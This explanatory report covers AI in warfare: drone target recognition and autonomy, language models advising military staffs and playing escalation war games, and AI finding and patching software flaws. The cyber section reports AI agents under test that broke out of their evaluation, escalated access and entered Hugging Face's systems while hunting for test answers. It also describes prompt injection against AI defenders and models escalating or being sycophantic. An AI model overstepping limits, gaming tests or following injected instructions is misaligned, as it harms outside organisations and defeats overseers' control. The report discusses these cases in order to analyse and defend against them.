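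An interceptor's software has an easier task than a ground-attack drone's because it has to detect one distinctive shape against the sky, usually with no civilians nearby. But friendly aircraft may be nearby, as they were when Patriot batteries shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003.

### How the guidance fails

Ihor Matviyuk, whose firm Aero Center makes semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. A net or a layer of branches hides the outline that a model has learned. CSIS credits AI with seeing through camouflage and decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists camouflaged and fast-moving targets among the difficulties that have slowed AI's use. Both can be true at different times, since software trained on last month's netting may fail against this month's.

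Decoys exploit the opposite error by showing the model a familiar outline where there is no real target. If a pilot picks the decoy, terminal guidance will steer the drone into it. A drone that selects its own target is easier to fool in one respect, because no pilot is there to notice that the "tank" has left no tracks. Civilians in Zaporizhzhia have also tried to mislead the cameras. Petrol stations there have put plastic sheeting at various angles around their gas tanks, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. Even if this works, the drone may hit something else at the station.

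Bad weather can make sensors malfunction, and fog or snow changes the camera's images. This change is a form of distribution shift, which also reduced Maven's detection rates. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the Russian system had learned in virtual reality to track objects. Simulated training is cheap, but it can also cause distribution shift, because a real petrol station has shadows, parked cars and dirt that the simulation may lack.

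The software may give no sign that conditions have changed. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An Air Force general gave these figures to the news site Defense One, according to Military Times. Allowing that system to attack only when its confidence was high would not have made it safe.

A drone can also lose its lock when smoke or trees hide the target, or when the target moves quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The test that NPR watched, with a car on a dirt road, suggests progress, although nobody was jamming the drone or trying to hide. Some software searches for a lost target and locks on again. If it locks on to a similar truck nearby, the software has chosen the new target,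 not the pilot. Whether a drone follows only a pilot's choice therefore depends partly on how its makers programmed it to respond to a lost lock.

Software can recognise an object without identifying which side it belongs to. The Fourth Law's software recognises vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects, but Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and soldiers on both sides drive civilian cars. SkyFall is quietly testing software that can recognise people. It would still have to distinguish soldiers from farmers, and soldiers who are fighting from those who are surrendering. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that opponents of such weapons fear they will confuse civilians with combatants.

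The accounts of these drones by makers, officials and reporters include no confirmed case of the software mistaking a civilian or a friendly soldier for a target. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed civilians, but it is not a confirmed case of this error. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone towards that particular petrol station. It hit a wall on the way to what were probably the propane tanks. The software may have recognised the tanks correctly and failed to steer around a building. Even flawless recognition would not have made the attack safe for the people there, because the operators had sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city.

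The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. A drone that has lost its link sends back no video and usually destroys itself. The crew may never learn what their drone hit unless another drone is filming, as at Borysivka.

### What the pilot gives up

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a person. Matviyuk said that the operator always commands the impact "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". His estimate that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets is a second reason to keep a pilot, who can find some of the targets the software misses. The estimate does not measure how often the software would choose the wrong target. He also wants people to gradually do less of the drone operator's job, and thinks automatic targeting suits large offensives in which targets are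 not camouflaged. His objection to leaving the final decision to software could therefore weaken as the software improves.

Ukraine's government reportedly bars AI from the final stage of an attack, but it is discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule. The tests in Crimea and Kokhanovsky's account suggest that some Ukrainian units have already given AI a larger role in attacks than the companies say they give it.

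With terminal guidance, the "final decision" is in practice the decision to lock on, which may come half a minute before impact. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions. They can do so only while the link works. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the case for autonomy is strongest when communications are lost, but that its errors are also most dangerous then, because no person can step in.

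Terminal guidance takes away less human control than it might seem to, because a pilot also cannot call off an ordinary drone once jamming cuts the link. That drone comes down somewhere with its explosive. At a hit rate of 15%, crews would launch about 667 drones to hit 100 targets, and 567 would miss. At 75%, they would launch about 133, and 33 would miss. If the reported rates are even roughly right, guidance greatly reduces the number of armed drones that come down in the wrong place.

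Guidance can cause harm when something changes after the drone locks onto its target, for example if a family walks up to the vehicle. The drone will probably hit them, whereas jamming might have made an unguided one miss. Weighing this risk properly would require knowing how often pilots with a working link break off an attack in the last seconds. Crews can limit the risk by locking on late, but a lock at 300 metres is useless if the jammer has already cut the link at 800. An early lock seems reasonable for a military vehicle on an empty road near the front, but it is much harder to justify on a street where people are walking.

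A drone that selects its own target needs no link at any stage, emits no signal that could reveal it, and does not tie up a trained pilot, but using one means giving up far more human control. Nobody sees the target area when the drone arrives. An expert told UNN that an error during a 200 km autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. Kokhanovsky said that whatever his drones found in the area would die. The only human safeguard left is choosing the area and the kinds of object to attack, which people have to do before launch, without knowing who will be there.

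## Language models as advisers in war games and planning

Language models are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. They affect a war through what people in headquarters read, unlike the software in an attack drone, which processes camera images and steers motors. US military staffs used language models, including the one in Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran.

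### What staffs ask for

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists and engineers on its operations floor during the Iran war. In an interview with Vincent (2026) for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, the command's chief data and AI officer said they built roughly 33 tools in the first two weeks. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes some of them. One tool collected State Department cables and summarised those that affected access to bases or airspace. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four to five hours of staff time. About half of the tools are still in use. These figures all come from one official, and nobody has independently confirmed them.

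The 15 seconds do not include checking the summary. If an officer spent an hour comparing it with the records, the command would still save at least three hours of work a day.

Staffs also want models to search files, draft plans and forecast an opponent's next move. Forecasts are the hardest of these to check. A planner can phone an airfield to ask whether it is open, but has no similar way to verify a 70% chance that the enemy will attack on Thursday. Even after Thursday, that single outcome would hardly test the estimate. The staff would have to compare many forecasts with outcomes, as with Lavender's scores.

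### Fluent errors

A language model may state something false as confidently as the true statements around it, and the reader has no picture to check it against. In Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, a computing lecturer argues that these models are built to produce an answer rather than to say "I don't know". He and his colleagues found that non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise.

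A model can also invent support for a claim. It may cite a report that does not exist, which is fairly easy to catch with a search. It takes longer to catch a real report cited for something it doesn't contain, because someone has to read it.

A third fault is that models tend to agree with the user. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. A related risk, according to Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, in POLITICO Magazine's *‘Swarms of Killer Robots’* (2025), is that long conversations with a poorly calibrated model could lead to ill-advised escalation. She also described nearly the opposite problem, that companies train public models to discourage violence, which makes them ill-suited to an organisation that must prepare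 to use lethal force.

In the spring of 2026, an error of this kind almost led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays the details. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Thorne, military aircraft were already in the air when an official looked more closely and found the error.

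The account rests on unnamed sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, so it is unclear whether the chatbot misread a real document or made something up. The formatting may have mattered as much as the original mistake, because readers of a standard report would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence, whereas anyone who saw the chat would have known to be wary.

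Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, blames the choice of tool, saying in Daily Caller News Foundation's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably should not have been given this job. But a ban on commercial chatbots might change little if, as a former senior official told CNN, the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Tyler Saltsman recommends smaller models trained for military work, which his company sells. Such a model might have more information about ships' manifests, but it could still give wrong answers in fluent prose.

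Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, expects engineers to eventually stop language models from inventing statements. In MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*, he warns that bad data will remain and that trained people are best at detecting it. The Minab strike supports his distinction between invented statements and bad data, because a model that never invented anything would still have summarised the outdated target record as evidence of a military site.

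### Fifteen thousand items about one house

In an interview that appeared on the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026, Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI division, gave an example of how a system can mislead its user without inventing anything. *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023) announced his appointment that year as CENTCOM's first AI adviser. The Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-linked outlet, relayed his example, drawing on the news agency Fars.

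In a hypothetical example reported by an Iranian outlet, someone suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks that a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. They ask an AI system to find evidence for the suspicion instead of testing it. Within seconds the system may return 15,000 items that seem to support it, but the house may still be the wrong target. The outlet has an obvious interest in criticising US targeting, but the reasoning does not depend on who reported it.

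Many of the 15,000 items may go back to the same source. Suppose an informant says that fighters use the house. A drone crew sent to look writes "suspected militant house" in its log, a daily summary repeats the phrase, and another agency quotes the summary. A search now finds four documents, but only one person has claimed to know anything about the house.

Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance that the house has a military use at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a report like the informant's is twice as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. After n independent reports of this quality, the odds are (1/9) × 2ⁿ. One report raises the chance to 18%, and five from people with separate knowledge raise it to 78%. If all 15,000 items repeat the first informant, n is still 1, so the chance stays at 18%.

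The wording of a request also matters, because a system asked only for evidence that a house is military will return every sighting of a black pickup near a checkpoint and every suspicious phone that passed through the neighbourhood. An ordinary house in a war zone might yield a similar number of items. If 95% of military houses and 90% of civilian houses would yield at least 10,000 items, finding that many raises the probability that a house is military from 10% to only 10.5%. Staff could measure the civilian rate by running the same request on houses they know to be civilian.

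Asking for contrary evidence makes the system search for different records. It might find that the pickup belongs to a plumber, or that children leave the house for school every morning. One such record could outweigh thousands of loose associations. But a model that tends to agree with its user may supply weak objections as readily as weak support, and if it finds no contrary evidence, that may only mean that nobody collected the relevant information. It is better to give the system two explanations, such as that the house is a fighter's base or a plumber's home, and ask which records would differ between them.

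The system should also trace each item to its origin. At ten seconds each, 15,000 items take almost 42 hours to read. If they all come from a dozen original reports, an analyst could instead spend half an hour on each report and finish in six hours. The Young Journalists Club describes a separate interview in which Moore likewise wanted users to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before a final decision.

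Getting a second opinion from another headquarters does not help much if both use the same model on the same files. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the differences in thinking that let people notice what a shared model misses.

### Models in charge of nations

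Researchers have also asked whether a model's advice leans towards escalation, meaning more forceful or more dangerous action in a conflict. In the best-known experiments, models make a nation's decisions in a war game.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations and had one model control all eight in each game. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose every nation's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from negotiation and trade to invasion and nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. Each game began from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

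To score escalation, Rivera and colleagues gave each type of action a weight.

| Type of action | Weight |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing, such as a show of force | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, even from the neutral start, and tended to build up arms. They rarely used nuclear weapons. The base version of GPT-4 was the most erratic. It had not been further trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may partly explain the escalation, because writing on international relations focuses more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down.

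The average score can hide large differences in danger. If all eight nations posture twice in a day, their total score is 64, slightly more than the 60 for a single nuclear strike. Readers therefore need the count of each type of action as well as the average.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action could differ, so a model could promise restraint while attacking. Both sides acted at the same time.

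Payne scored actions on a ladder of 30 options adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out strategic nuclear war. The rules also included accidents, in which the action that occurred was more severe than the one the model had chosen.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 base version | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash |
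| Sides | Eight nations, all run by one model | Two nuclear powers |
| Games | Ten per model from each of three starting situations | 21 |
| Length | 14 turns per game | 329 turns in total |
| Nuclear use | Rare | Tactical use in 95% of games |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of Payne's 21 games. All-out strategic nuclear war was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply.

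The two studies used different games, so the difference between their results does not show that newer models are more warlike. Payne started every game in a crisis between two nuclear powers and gave the players an escalation ladder with many nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues included games that started in peace, and they gave the players many more ways to cooperate. Comparing old and new models would require running both in the same game.

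### From the games to a real staff

No lives were at stake in these games, which is a serious limitation with human players because a person who drops a bomb on a map might hesitate over a real city. The limitation applies differently to a model, which has nothing to lose in a real headquarters either. For a model, the games' relevance depends on how closely their prompts resemble real requests. A prompt about fictional leaders on an escalation ladder resembles a thriller or a strategy exercise, and a model may continue it accordingly, whereas a real staff officer is more likely to ask for a summary of last night's radar reports.

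Small changes to the set-up can also change the outcome. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time. When the game had a known deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of the time. These rates come from only a handful of games, but the contrast is a reason not to call a model "cautious" based on one kind of test. If an officer added a deadline to the prompt, the same model might switch from advising restraint to advising an attack.

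This sensitivity also gives staffs a way to reduce the problem. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the design of an earlier war game and added two simple interventions that required no retraining. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game, and they concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. This is good evidence that escalation in such games is not a fixed property of the models, but weaker evidence that the models are safe. An intervention that works in a known game may fail in a crisis nobody anticipated, and a model steered towards restraint could understate a real threat.

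Neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne included a human staff between the model and the action. A real commander would be very unlikely to accept a recommendation to use nuclear weapons just because a model made it. People would find it much harder to notice a summary that calls a routine naval exercise "preparations for an attack", or leaves out the message announcing it. The Chinese ship case was an error of this kind, and several people handled it before anyone caught it. Experiments on how often a model picks a nuclear option do not measure how often it distorts a report.

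People also escalate in war games. In 1983 senior American officials played Proud Prophet, a war game that ended in a nuclear exchange that would have killed half a billion people at the outset, according to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Researchers therefore need to compare a language model's rate of simulated nuclear use with that of human players before drawing conclusions about the model.

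*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compares how teams drawn from 214 national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with those of the human teams, but the models could be more aggressive and differed on individual actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. The team discussions that the models simulated showed a "farcical harmony".

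That harmony is a reason not to replace a staff with several copies of a model, since a staff is useful partly because someone may object, as one officer on the Vincennes did. The harmony also limits what a planner can learn by having models play the enemy's leadership, because real leaders disagree with one another. Payne still sees such simulations as a powerful tool for strategic analysis if researchers calibrate them against what is known of human reasoning. A planner could reasonably use one to find moves the staff had overlooked, and an officer could then judge those moves on their merits. The 95% in Payne's games is no basis for estimating how likely a real adversary is to use nuclear weapons.

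### When both sides react quickly

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, argues that armed forces are moving towards a "battlefield singularity", where war moves too fast for humans to control. He told Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people might then have no way to pause the fighting. Critics made a similar argument about target selection at a Washington hearing, which Oliverio (2026) covered in September in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

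The danger exists even if neither side wants war. Suppose one country moves missile trucks for an exercise, and its neighbour's software reports preparations for an attack. The neighbour disperses its aircraft as a precaution. The first country's software reports the dispersal as preparation for a strike, so its commanders raise the alert level, which the neighbour's software also detects. Each report describes a real movement but gives the wrong reason for it, and each side's reaction then gives the other side's software more apparent evidence of a coming attack.

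Suppose leaders need two hours to find out that the trucks were on an exercise. If each reaction takes six hours, they learn this before the neighbour has reacted. If software and standing orders cut each reaction to ten minutes, the two sides will have reacted 12 times by then.

The danger of those 12 reactions depends on their size. If each is 20% stronger than the one before, the last is almost nine times as strong as the original movement (1.2¹²), but if each is 20% weaker, the last has only 7% of its strength (0.8¹²). Speed therefore makes a tendency to overreact much more dangerous, because the reactions accumulate before leaders can correct them, but it does not cause escalation by itself. This makes Payne's finding that threats usually provoked escalation worrying, although his players had no outside source that could tell them a movement was only an exercise.

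Moore, by contrast, has argued that faster AI should leave more time for human judgment, not replace it. When he was appointed in 2023, he and Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Fox News that the aim was to digest data quickly and help leaders make decisions, not to make decisions for them.

If an outside event sets the deadline, assembling the facts faster leaves a leader more time to think. Suppose a president has an hour to respond, and the staff needs 40 minutes to assemble the facts. Software that does the job in five minutes, followed by 15 minutes of checking, doubles the president's time to think from 20 minutes to 40. Extra time can change a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of John F. Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike on the Soviet missiles, but six days after learning of the missiles Kennedy announced a naval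 blockade.

The time saved is less likely to last when the deadline comes from fear that the other side will act first. If both countries can now prepare an attack in 20 minutes instead of an hour, each has a reason to act sooner. Leaders can resist that pressure when their forces would survive a first strike, because waiting is then less dangerous. They can also require that someone confirm a software warning from another source before any military response. In the case of the Chinese ship, the people planning the boarding had time to look again, but an air defence crew with 20 seconds to decide does not, and a written summary would be of little use to it.

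Exercises could measure whether a real staff would use the saved time to think. The US Air Force's DASH experiments recorded how much more quickly software produced plans, but the public accounts do not describe what commanders did with the extra minutes.

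## AI in cyber defence

Language models can read both reports and program code, and by 2026 the best of them were finding security flaws in common software faster than people could repair them. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its owner never permitted. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of such a flaw, and a patch is a repair. Defenders and intruders search for flaws in the same way.

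Once a flaw is found, the defender still has to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine, while an intruder needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. A researcher at Anthropic reported it, and the company's model Claude wrote a working exploit. Kernel developers released a four-line fix in mid-October 2026, but at the end of the month two large distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, had not finished their own versions. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed, and saw someone scanning the internet, apparently looking for them.

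### Finding and repairing flaws

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested automated repair in a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes how seven finalist teams built systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 of those 54, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

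The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. Unplanted flaws are better evidence than planted ones, which may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. DARPA then paid finalists to search important open-source packages, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the widely quoted $152 per task as the cost of one successful submission. A submission could be either a patch or a demonstration that a flaw exists, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models and patched 43 planted flaws, which is about $8,300 per patched flaw. That figure is too high for a single team, because the teams duplicated one another's work.

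In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is the most informative of these because it counts flaws that were fixed.

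OpenAI used an unreleased model in a similar search of the Linux kernel in October. Hackaday reports that it found 2,300 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,700 and built 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Each exploit cost about $1,279, while a well-known hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to kernel developers, but an intruder with the same model could build the same exploits at a similar cost.

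### How fast the capability grows

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this growth with tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

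The newest models did so well that the tests could barely measure the limits of their ability. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, so the results understate what a well-funded user could achieve.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack three times. The simulated networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. AISI doesn't claim that the models would succeed against a real network monitored by staff.

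### The repair backlog

If an organisation's AI tools find 500 flaws a week in its software and its staff repair 100, the backlog grows by 400 a week and reaches 10,400 after half a year. The tools did not create these flaws, and each repair makes the software safer. But an attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaws, so each week a flaw goes unrepaired gives the attacker another chance to exploit it.

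The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already found. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Which flaws are in the backlog matters more than how many. Suppose that 25 of the 500 weekly flaws are serious, that the staff have 1,000 hours a week and that each repair takes ten hours. If they first spend an hour assessing each flaw, they have time for only 50 repairs instead of 100, but they can make sure those include all 25 serious flaws.

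| Invented example | Repair in order of arrival | Assess all, repair serious flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on assessment | 0 | 500 |
| Repairs per week | 100 | 50 |
| Serious flaws repaired per week | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Backlog after 26 weeks | 10,400 | 11,700 |
| Serious flaws in that backlog | 520 | 0 |

Staff who assess flaws before fixing them end up with a longer backlog but much safer software. The gain is smaller in practice because assessors make mistakes and an intruder can combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

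Anthropic's own figures show a similar bottleneck. Its researchers have used Claude to search open-source projects, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count.

| Anthropic's open-source search, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Of those, confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
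| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws, is harsher. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, although VulnCheck's separate tracking credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws.

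VulnCheck also doubts how dangerous the findings are, because attackers are known to have used only two of those 442, or 0.45%. But attackers use very few published flaws of any kind. Hackaday cites about 200 known exploited flaws on a US government list, compared with roughly 95,000 published in 2026, or 0.2%. The lists differ and two cases are too few for a firm comparison, but the 0.45% figure doesn't show that Anthropic's findings are unusually harmless.

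Organisations that repair their own code have done better. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update, up from about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft and these businesses have paid staff and control their own code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

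### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that Apple's operating systems and thousands of Windows applications use. In January 2026 he ended curl's payments for reported flaws because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Since the spring, he writes, invented reports have almost disappeared, but accurate ones now arrive in numbers that are harder to handle. The security inbox for OpenSSL, which encrypts much internet traffic, went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

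Curl later joined a free scanning service from Anthropic and received 45 vulnerability reports in one message. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged that five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

By this count, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a security problem. This difference helps explain why maintainers complain about quality even though Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94% includes duplicates and problems that maintainers will not fix. The curl project had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, so a different project might have accepted more of the 45 reports as security problems.

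The same service had earlier found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A project that ignored AI reports to save time would have missed it.

Automated repair is less mature than automated search. Stenberg found some of the suggested patches almost exactly right, but people usually had to write the fix. One report was completely wrong, and its patch would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, nevertheless lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This is reasonable for customers who can test the patches themselves, but risky for others.

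The strain has changed how the curl project handles vulnerability reports. Its maintainers refused all such reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

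### False alarms and hostile instructions

Defenders also use AI to watch networks for intruders, but very few network events are part of a real attack. Suppose a network records a million events a day and 20 of them belong to an intrusion. A detector that flags 90% of those 20 and 0.1% of everything else will produce 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, checking all these alarms would take 85 hours a day, or about eleven analysts working eight-hour days.

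The intruder in this example has left 18 chances to be caught, and an analyst needs to recognise only one. Raising the detector's threshold to cut false alarms may therefore do little to help a noisy intruder, but the detector could then miss a careful one who causes only two or three suspicious events. Analysts can also see a correct alarm and fail to act on it. Staff who have learned to rely on a detector may take the absence of alarms as proof that nobody has broken in.

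An AI defender can also become a target. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it can confuse the two. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker may hide an instruction to treat a file as harmless in an email, a log or a code comment. If the model only writes summaries, the attack may produce a misleading one, which is hard to notice because models can also invent or omit things without being attacked. If the model can change settings or disconnect machines, the attacker may be able to use its access rights.

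Training AI agents on examples of hijacking attacks does not reliably protect them. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained agents on a larger collection of attacks. The agents became easier to hijack in three of four tests. It is safer to assume that some hostile instructions will work, and to limit what an agent can do without a person's approval.

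### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions on its own, and it can exceed its assignment even when nobody has tricked it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote that the agents came from several models, mainly an unreleased research model, and ran with reduced safeguards during a test of their hacking skills. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

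According to Dubach's chronology, which is based on Hugging Face's account, the first recorded action was on 9 July. The agents entered the company's working systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents gained higher access rights once inside and moved between internal systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions.

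The agents do not seem to have been trying to do damage. OpenAI said they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This made little difference to Hugging Face at the time, because it had to contain an intruder whose origin and purpose it did not know.

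Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and worked with the software maker JFrog on a previously unknown flaw that the agents had used.

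A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August showed that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report lists two earlier incidents. In May, agents used a shared internal system to communicate with one another in an unexpected way, and in early July they compromised that system and caused an outage. Either incident could have been a reason to stop the tests until someone understood it.

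The breach does not show how often an ordinary defensive product would do this, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and was testing the models' ability to attack. But the danger also exists in legitimate defence. An agent testing a company's network might follow a connection to a supplier because that helps with the task, and it can exploit whatever stands in the way. The agent can disobey an instruction to stay inside the company's network, so the company also needs technical limits on what the agent can reach, monitoring that the agent cannot alter, and someone with the authority to stop the test at the first action outside its scope.

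### Restricted or open access

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. Anyone with such a model could exploit flawed software far more cheaply, so Anthropic wanted the defenders of the most important systems to have it first. In June it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would extend access to the model to about 150 more organisations.

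A head start can be much more useful to defenders if they assess flaws before repairing them. In the invented backlog, staff who assess first can repair all 650 serious flaws in 26 weeks, while staff who repair flaws in order of arrival fix only 130 of them.

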